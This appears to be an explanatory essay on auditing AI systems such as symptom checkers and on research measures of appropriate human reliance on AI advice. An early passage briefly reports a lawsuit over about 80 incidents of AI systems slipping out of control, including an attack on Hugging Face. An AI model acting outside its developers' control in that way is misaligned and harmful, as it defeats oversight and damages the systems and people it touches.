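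Financial ties make the problem worse. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially, a condition Accenture does not obviously meet. California's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than anything in the White House accord, but they cover only audits of compliance with state law.

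Public funding would remove much of this pressure, as would a levy on AI companies that a regulator used to pay auditors it chose. Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would rather withhold. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents of lost control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, but a company that expects one has a reason to be careful.

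Independent auditors still need enough time and staff. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one researcher said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who use AI have to decide how far to rely on it, and they pass on any mistakes they miss to anyone who relies on their report.

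### Audits that go out of date

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day of the test. If a company updates its symptom checker every two months and hires an auditor once a year, it will release five untested versions for every tested one. An update in March could make the app worse at recognizing heart attacks, and patients would keep relying on the result of the January audit.

Illinois will partly address the problem by requiring developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But developers write those reports themselves, and the outside audit is still annual.

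For a symptom checker, the certificate could name the version that the auditor tested and lapse when the company changes the model. A full audit after every update would cost too much for many companies, but rerunning the same 100 heart-attack cases might take only minutes. The auditor would have to keep the cases secret and replace some regularly, or developers could tune the app to pass. This check would catch a drop in accuracy on known kinds of case, but it could miss a new fault that none of the cases touched, so the auditor would still need complaints and near-miss reports from actual use.

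### From the certificate to the answer on the screen

Even if a perfect, up-to-date audit shows that the app is right about chest pain nine times in ten, the woman does not know whether it is right tonight, and she must either act on its answer or reject it. A passenger seldom faces this problem, because she has no decisions to make once the plane has taken off.

An institution's audit gives the user a starting estimate of how often the app is right, and the interface gives her reasons to raise or lower that estimate for a particular answer. Suppose the app shows a warning when a case looks unusual, and the warning appears on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the app is 90% accurate, 1,000 consultations produce 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The warning appears on 90 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so an answer with a warning has a 64% chance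 of being right (90 out of 140). If the app were less accurate and the warning rates stayed the same, that chance would be lower.

| Accuracy found by the audit | Chance that an answer without a warning is right | Chance that an answer with a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 64% |
| 60% | 73% | 23% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a user needs to know both the app's overall accuracy and whether an answer carries a warning. An answer with the same warning is still more likely right than wrong if it comes from the better app, but is probably wrong if it comes from the worse one. A user who saw only the warning could not tell which case applied, and one who knew only the app's accuracy would treat all its answers alike.

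Users can't easily work out the starting estimate themselves. Many patients, like the students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, never find out whether the advice they followed was correct. An auditor can measure how often the advice is correct by using a set of cases with known diagnoses.

The interface needs auditing as well. Testing only the model won't show whether the warning appears on half of the wrong answers, or whether people notice it, since users often miss errors. Knowles and Richards similarly distinguish an AI component from the system around it. A system can be trustworthy despite a faulty component if the rest of the system compensates, and a good component does not guarantee a good system. Their example is a workflow that ignores a model's prediction when the model's confidence falls below a certain level.

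A symptom checker could work the same way. When the warning appears on a case of chest pain, the app could withhold its verdict and connect the woman to a nurse, so she doesn't have to work out what a 64% chance means while she is frightened. The designers would have to choose the level of doubt at which this happens. If they set it too low, the nurses won't be able to answer everyone who needs them, and if they set it too high, the app will miss some heart attacks. An auditor can measure both kinds of failure before patients use the app, and a regulator can decide how many of each to allow.

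## How to tell whether reliance was warranted

A symptom checker's accuracy does not show whether patients rely on it as they should. Patients may already agree with the good advice they follow, or have good reason to follow advice that turns out to be bad. Researchers call relying neither too much nor too little "appropriate reliance", and they define it in three main ways. They compare people's decisions with the correct answers, with what people could have expected at the time, or with the best anyone could have done with the same information. The same person's reliance can be appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under another.

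To compare them, suppose a user reads 100 written cases and judges whether each patient needs care today. She then sees an AI's answer to each case and may change her own. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 60 cases, only the AI's is right in 20, only hers is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Alone, the AI would score 80 and she would score 70. Because each question has only two possible answers, they disagree in exactly the 30 cases where only one of them is right.

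She keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. When it disagrees, she switches to its answer in a random 80% of cases. On average, she ends up with 16 of the 20 answers that only the AI had right and keeps 2 of the 10 that only she had right. With the 60 that both had right, she scores 78, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI.

### Comparing decisions with the correct answers

Under the most common definition of warranted reliance, people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose an AI advises a user on 100 cases. It is right in 80, and she ends up with its answer in 76 of them, or 95%. It is wrong in the other 20, and she rejects its answer in only 2 of them, or 10%.

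Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that such figures mix judgement with coincidence. In 60 of the 76 cases, the AI only confirmed what the user already thought, so her final answer does not show whether she relied on it. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and one that fails to help a doctor who would have been wrong anyway.

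They therefore have people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, a method from research on human advisers. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. In the other four, the person either switches to right advice, ignores right advice, resists wrong advice or gives in to it. Two ratios summarize these outcomes, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their terms:

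- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

The user in the example has a RAIR of 16/20, or 0.8, and an RSR of 2/10, or 0.2. These add up to 1, which is also the average total for someone who decides at random, because a person who follows the AI in a share *p* of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, has on average a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time can expect a total above 1.

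According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explainable AI, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the two ratios together lead to complementary performance, in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. In the example, that means scoring more than 80, and the score depends on both ratios:

Score = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

RAIR counts for twice as much as RSR here because there are twice as many cases that only the AI gets right as cases that only the person gets right. If one screen design produces a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.3, and another produces 0.6 and 0.7, the second has the higher average (0.65 against 0.60) but the lower score (79 against 81). On a task where people were more often right than the AI, the second design could easily score higher.

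*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found such a trade-off in practice. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall. Whether such explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong, and vice versa, which varies by task.

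Both ratios also require a first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions do not include one, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. A patient who opens a symptom checker may have no opinion to record, and asking her to form one changes the situation researchers want to study.

### Comparing decisions with what people could expect

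*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the common definition of appropriate reliance outcome-graded and raises two objections to it. First, nobody can apply it until the result is known. A patient who chose the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the treatment failed. Second, it can give different verdicts on identical decisions. If two loan applications contain the same information, an AI may predict that both borrowers will repay, and a loan officer may accept both predictions. If one borrower then repays and the other defaults, by this definition the officer relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although he had no way to tell them apart.

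They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise keep her own answer. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, and that choice is still right on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if an AI's errors are random, nobody can detect them, and the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average and never follow it if it is worse. They designed their ratios for tasks in which many errors are systematic and a careful person could learn to spot them.

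Fok and Weld also show that people can have perfect outcome-graded reliance and still get poor results. In their example, Avery can classify 80% of a set of images correctly and Blake 50%. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves, so Avery is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, and the gap between them comes from their own ability. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge a person and an AI by their overall performance together.

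The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the user with the 100 cases. When she disagreed with the AI, she accepted wrong advice 8 times and rejected right advice only 4 times, which looks like over-reliance. But if she knows only that the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, she should always follow it. That would raise her score from 78 to 80, so under the strategy definition she relied on it too little. A researcher who looked only at her mistakes might add a warning about AI errors. If the warning made her follow the AI less often without helping her choose when to follow it, her score would fall.

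Whether a person's reliance was warranted can also depend on how much she knows. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information she might base her expectations on. She may know only the AI's past performance. She may also recognize the type of case, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow. Or she may know that certain answers are more dependable, for example because the AI rarely gives a false positive. They think an AI's explanation seldom adds much unless it lets her verify the answer.

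Suppose the screen in the example shows a warning flag on 12 of the 30 disagreements. The AI is right in 4 of those 12 cases and in 16 of the other 18. The user should keep her own answer when she sees the flag and otherwise follow the AI. She would then get 8 of the flagged disagreements and 16 of the rest right, for a score of 84. Her RAIR would still be 0.8, but her RSR would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

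She should have followed the AI in all 30 disagreements without the flag, but in only 18 with it. She actually followed it in 24, which is too few without the flag and too many with it. Researchers who say that people over-relied on an AI therefore need to say what those people could see. The strategy definition also depends on people's estimates of their own ability and the AI's, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that performance may drop if those estimates are poor.

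### How often people follow the AI, and in which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy definition into something researchers can calculate. Their framework covers decisions in which a person must choose between her own answer and the AI's. They start with her reliance level, the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

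γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often each party is right in each kind of case. A scoring rule, *S*, gives the payoff for each answer. In the 100-case example, each right answer earns one point, and the scores below are totals over all 100.

The rational baseline, R∅, is the best expected score available to someone who has to pick one party and follow it every time:

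R∅ = the larger of E[S(AI's answer, truth)] and E[S(person's answer, truth)]

The rational benchmark, R, is the best expected score for someone who can choose case by case, using everything visible at the time. If *v* stands for that information, she picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff given *v*:

R = E[ the larger of E(S(AI's answer, truth) given v) and E(S(person's answer, truth) given v) ]

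With the flag on the screen, the baseline in the example is 80 and the benchmark is 84. The difference between them, Δ = R − R∅, is the most that the person and the AI could gain by combining what they know, which here is 4 answers. The benchmark also determines the appropriate reliance level, which is 18/30, or 60%. Guo and colleagues say that a person over-relies if her level is above this and under-relies if it is below.

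To find out why she fell short, they calculate another score, the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ(γ). This is the best possible score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as she did but can choose when. The user followed it in 24 disagreements. A rational decision-maker with that quota would first follow it in the 18 disagreements without a flag, where the AI is right 16 times. She would then have to follow it in 6 flagged cases, where it would be right about twice, and would keep her own answer in the remaining 6, where she would be right about 4 times. Her score would be 60 + 16 + 2 + 4, or 82.

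The user's actual score, B, was 78. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between B and R into two losses and express each as a share of Δ:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ = (84 − 82) ÷ 4 = 0.5
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ = (82 − 78) ÷ 4 = 1

Of the 6 answers she lost, 2 came from following the AI too often and 4 from following it in the wrong cases. These two errors have different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people the AI's accuracy if they misjudge how often it is right. If people cannot tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, they may need better information about each case, or a stronger incentive to use the information they have.

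Other ways of responding to the same AI show why both losses matter:

| What the user does in disagreements | Score | RAIR | RSR | Answers lost by following at the wrong rate | Answers lost by following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in 60%, at random | 76 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| Follows the AI in 80%, at random | 78 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4 | 0 |
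| Follows the AI unless it shows a flag | 84 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The user who follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements relies on it exactly as often as they should, but gets the worst score. If a company taught its users to follow the AI less often without teaching them when to follow it, it could eliminate their over-reliance and leave them with more wrong answers.

Schoeffer and colleagues similarly distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality, for tasks in which people see the AI's answer from the start. In their example, an AI is right about seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. A person who follows its advice seven times could score anywhere from 40% to 100%. She gets all ten right if she overrides exactly the three wrong answers, but only four if she follows those three and overrides three right ones.

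They also warn that a new feature can raise accuracy just by making people follow a good AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studied AI advice based on several kinds of data, may be an example. Explanations raised measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently, and they caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

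Unlike RAIR and RSR, the scoring rule accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. Suppose the woman with chest pain is inclined to go to hospital, but her symptom checker advises her to wait. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, she should wait only if the advice is more than about 98% likely to be right (50/51). If the app is right only nine times in ten, she should go, even though nine times in ten she will have rejected right advice and a researcher using the outcome definition would record under-reliance. This partly answers how strong the evidence must be when an error could be fatal, but someone still has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

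### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments, including Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. In that study, the AI was so much better than the participants that a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting them, so no change to the screen could have produced much complementary performance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying it.

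They also compared two of Lai and Tan's screens. One showed the AI's answer with a heatmap of the words that influenced it, and the other showed the AI's answer and overall accuracy. Participants had similar reliance losses with both, but a smaller discrimination loss when they saw the accuracy figure. This is surprising because an overall figure cannot show which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants learned something from the figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, which they did not learn from the heatmap. Participants may have combined the figure with their own sense of which reviews were difficult, but the reanalysis did not test this.

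In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. Together, the people and the AI did better than either alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference to the overall result. The explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

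The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, and they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Advising people to trust the AI less in general would therefore address the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations for such a task should help people see where the AI is likely to fail.

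The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, while others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, which means they were better at judging how often to follow the AI. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at judging when to follow it.

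RAIR and RSR require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, and this step may itself improve their reliance. People could therefore rely less appropriately on a symptom checker at home, where it shows its verdict immediately, than they did in an experiment that asked for their own answer first.

The reanalysis's benchmark depends on how likely each party is to be right given everything visible in a case, which is hard to estimate when every case is a different text and there are too few examples of each. Guo and colleagues' main figures treat the observed results as the true probabilities, so the rational decision-maker can know from hindsight who was right about a particular review. Fok and Weld criticized the outcome definition for a similar use of hindsight. Guo and colleagues present their main figures as an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held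 when they grouped similar cases and estimated a more cautious benchmark. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the discrimination losses.

Discrimination loss can also have more than one cause. A person may misjudge when the AI is likely to be right, or when she herself is. Guo and colleagues leave separating these errors to later work, and admit that a measure aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

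### What researchers measure in practice

Most experiments have used simpler measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which applies the outcome definition without considering the person's first answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, who study whether an AI's influence on people is beneficial or harmful.

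The same act can have contradictory labels under these views. Replacing one's own wrong answer with the AI's right one is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Comparing rates of over-reliance across these studies could therefore mean comparing successes with failures.

Even researchers who agree that over-reliance means following wrong advice may calculate it differently. The user in the 100-case example ended up with the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 cases it got wrong, a rate of 90%. If researchers count only the 10 of those cases in which she was right at first, she switched to the AI's answer in 8, a rate of 80%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those 8 by the 30 cases in which she and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 27%.

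There is no agreed threshold for excessive reliance either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests that researchers might use. By the first, reliance is excessive if people accept the AI's answers more often than the AI is right. The user in the example fails this test because her final answer matches the AI's 94% of the time, while the AI is right 80% of the time. By the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. She passes because she accepts 90% of the AI's wrong answers and 95% of its right ones. By the third and strictest, reliance is excessive if people give up a right answer for a wrong one more often than they give up a wrong answer for a right one. She does both 80% of the time, so she passes again, although choosing at random would also make the two rates equal.

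Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, appearing in 16 studies. Eight studies reported how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Five studies measured accuracy only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, a measure that *Knowing About Knowing* defines alongside RAIR and RSR. This measure leaves out the 70 cases in which the AI could not have changed the example user's mind, so she scores 60% (18 out of 30), compared with 78% overall.

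The review also raises doubts about how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Nearly half of the studies gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. It makes sense to test a public symptom checker on laypeople, but the results cannot show how a radiologist would respond to a tool that reads scans. A mistake also matters much less to a crowd worker judging hotel reviews or identifying birds than to a radiologist or a patient.

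Twenty of the studies asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. If Guo and colleagues are right about Fogliato's experiment, this design may make people's reliance look better than it would be in ordinary use. Most studies also measured single decisions, while users of a real product may change their habits as they see it succeed and fail.

Nearly all of these measures assume that each question has a known answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. With generative AI, often neither is true. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease may receive three sound paragraphs and one false claim about the notice period, and use half of the answer in a letter to her landlord. Researchers could check each claim and see which ones she used, but they would still have to decide how serious each mistake was. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have studied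 measures for such open-ended output very little.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance did follow the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and self-reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Figliè and colleagues used self-reports to compare a chatbot with a dashboard for factory managers, because a dashboard gives no advice to accept or reject. They called the result intended reliance and treated it as a precursor to behaviour.

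### The right level for the wrong reason

Even a perfect score on Guo and colleagues' measures does not establish that reliance was warranted in the full sense, because the score does not show why the user relied on the AI. Suppose the 100-case example has no warning flag, so the best policy is always to follow the AI. One user does this because she likes the hospital logo on the screen. She scores 80, the best anyone could do with the same information.

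Another user has learned from the AI's record that it is right in two out of three disagreements, so she follows it in two out of three, chosen at random. This is a natural mistake, since the AI is more likely than she is to be right in every disagreement. She scores about 77. In an experiment that tested only this version of the AI, the user who likes the logo would appear to be the better of the two.

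Then an update makes the AI worse, and it is now right in only 60 cases out of 100. The person and the AI are both right in 50 cases, only the AI is right in 10, only the person in 20, and neither in 20. They still disagree in 30 cases, but the AI is right in only 10 of them, so a person with no other information does best to always keep her own answer, which scores 70. The logo has not changed, so the user who likes it keeps following the AI and scores 60. The other user, once she has seen enough results to notice the decline, follows the AI in only a third of disagreements and scores about 67.

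| | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 80 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI because of the logo | 80 | 60 |
| Follows the AI as often as it is right in disagreements | 77 | 67 |

The first woman relied on the AI the right amount, but only by luck, because she was going by the logo. The second had a good reason to adjust her reliance, the AI's record, but she never reached the right level. On the working definition, warranted reliance requires both a suitable level and a response to evidence, so neither woman's reliance was warranted. A designer would have to help the first woman notice the AI's record and help the second work out how much to rely on the AI given that record.

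Researchers can check for both conditions by combining Guo and colleagues' calculations with the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for trust. They would run the experiment with at least two versions of the AI, calculate the appropriate reliance level for each, and see whether people's reliance changed to match. In the example, the appropriate level falls from 100% to zero. The user who likes the logo stays at 100%, and the one who follows the record drops from 67% to 33%, which is a change in the right direction but only about a third as large as it should be.

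Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker knows how accurate each version is, but real participants may not. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students adjusted to their adviser's accuracy only when they learned the correct answers. An experimenter who reports a large loss should therefore also report what participants knew about the AI's accuracy and when they learned it.

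## Whether users can tell good answers from bad ones

Users can adjust their reliance to the evidence only if they notice the evidence and know how to use it. A patient may know that her symptom checker is right about chest pain nine times in ten, but she can improve on that record only by spotting some of its mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that people are bad at recognizing wrong answers, even when checking would take only seconds.

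### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on the same page. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

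The second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. It leaves out the puzzles that participants solved without asking. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. A better measure of the harm is the change in correct answers. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% when it had the wrong answer and 71.0% when it had the right one. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, they solved about 51% overall, slightly more than those who worked alone.

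People could have gained much more by rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers, but they seldom noticed which ones were wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong advice.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. People without the time limit followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice (74.6% and 80.3% of the time). Those with the limit followed 72.3% of wrong advice and 67.4% of right advice. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, so haste may not have been the main problem.

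In a third experiment, with 450 people, participants were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they earned money for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither money nor feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). The experiment could not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. However, Jones and colleagues' students had adjusted to their adviser's record only when they learned the correct answers, which suggests that feedback matters.

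Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers rather than observing it directly, but the inference is plausible because the puzzle answers are easy to check. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and together they would cost $1.20 instead of the $1.10 stated in the puzzle.

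### Giving up "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can admit that she doesn't know and ask someone else, instead of accepting the answer or proposing a better one. For a patient with chest pain, this may be the safest choice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know.

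In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it nearly always did.

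Participants in the first experiment withheld 36% of their answers without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The drop was larger, from 44% to 3%, in a replication that showed people pre-recorded wrong answers. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the share of withheld answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers. Across the three experiments that measured correctness, people who had no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, because replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses would not have reduced the number of correct answers. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

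Some participants in that experiment could also earn ten cents for each right answer and lose ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for withholding an answer. Participants with AI withheld only 2% of their answers and got 17% right, while those without it withheld 21% and got 33% right. At these rates, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 8 cents. In two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payment at every question. Those with AI then withheld 7% or 8% of their answers, while those without it withheld roughly 40%.

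Under these payment rules, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was consistent with their mistaken belief that they were probably right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. This judges them partly with hindsight, since the paper mentions no feedback on earlier answers and participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had selected questions the model would get wrong. Someone who has usually found chatbots right about films might reasonably prefer an AI's answer to her own guess, and grading reliance by strategy would allow for that. Still, the experiments show that people could not recognize the answers as wrong, and that seeing an answer removed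 the doubt that might have made them look elsewhere.

The findings do not show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that was usually right. The researchers also suggest teaching people how language models fail, but a study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* gives some reason for caution. People who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI tended to be more overconfident.

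### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. At the time, most of the relevant experiments concerned prediction systems rather than chatbots.

They illustrate this with a maze. An AI says whether a path connects the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to take the AI's word or solve the maze herself, which may mean trying every route. If the AI highlights a path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much less work because she has only one route to trace. She can accept the answers that pass her check and save her effort for the mazes where the AI went wrong. She and the AI together can do better than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

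Most explanations that researchers had tested did not let users check the AI's answer. For example, an AI that detects fake hotel reviews might highlight the words that most influenced its verdict. The reader learns something about how the AI reached its verdict, but she still can't tell whether a real guest wrote the review. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations may help developers find faults in a model, but think they offer little to a user deciding about a single case, however accurately they describe the model's reasoning. If so, an explanation that supports what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a system reasons, may not help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer.

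Fok and Weld compared 29 published results to see whether people and an AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone:

| Could people check the answer using the explanation? | Did people and AI together outperform either alone? | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successful cases involved mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The unsuccessful ones included predicting stock prices, income and whether defendants would reoffend.

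The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations people could check while trying to explain results already published. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, people can look up the answer to a trivia question but not next month's share price. The table therefore cannot show whether people benefited from a good explanation or from a task that was easy to check. Fok and Weld say that most tasks do not allow easy checking, whatever the explanation.

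Even in the maze, users can check only some answers. They can confirm that there is a way through by following a valid path, but one blocked path doesn't prove that there is none. Symptom checkers have a similar limitation. When an app advises a woman to go to hospital, it can show her the symptom that justifies the trip. Advice to stay at home implies that nothing serious is wrong, which no single passage from a medical guideline can establish. She can check that the app reports the guideline accurately, but probably not that her pain is the kind the guideline describes.

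Later research has mostly supported the pessimistic part of the argument. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarizes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. It also cites another analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it more. Neither analysis tested whether explanations people can check work better than other explanations. Shaw and Nave's work with puzzles suggests that making an answer easy to check is not enough, because people may not bother to check it.

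*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which explanations did not lead people to override more wrong advice. The 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with an AI's help, and some also saw what the AI had concluded separately from the photographs and from the technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Participants followed the AI's overall advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, which was reasonable, since in ordinary use agreement might be real evidence that an answer is right. More worryingly, seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

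### Sources and evidence

Chatbots now commonly give explanations and links to sources with their answers. To test the two features separately, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI supplied a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but did not describe how the model had produced it.

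The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's:

| What appeared with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but participants still agreed with 68.2% of the wrong answers.

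Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, so many cannot have checked the sources. Those who did could benefit. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. People also spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers when sources were available. But 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources, so they took the presence of links as a sign of quality.

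Relying on source links was safer in the experiment than it would be in many real products, because the links all led to real, relevant pages whose information was mostly accurate. An app that attached irrelevant links to its answers might reassure the same users just as well. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, even good sources raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

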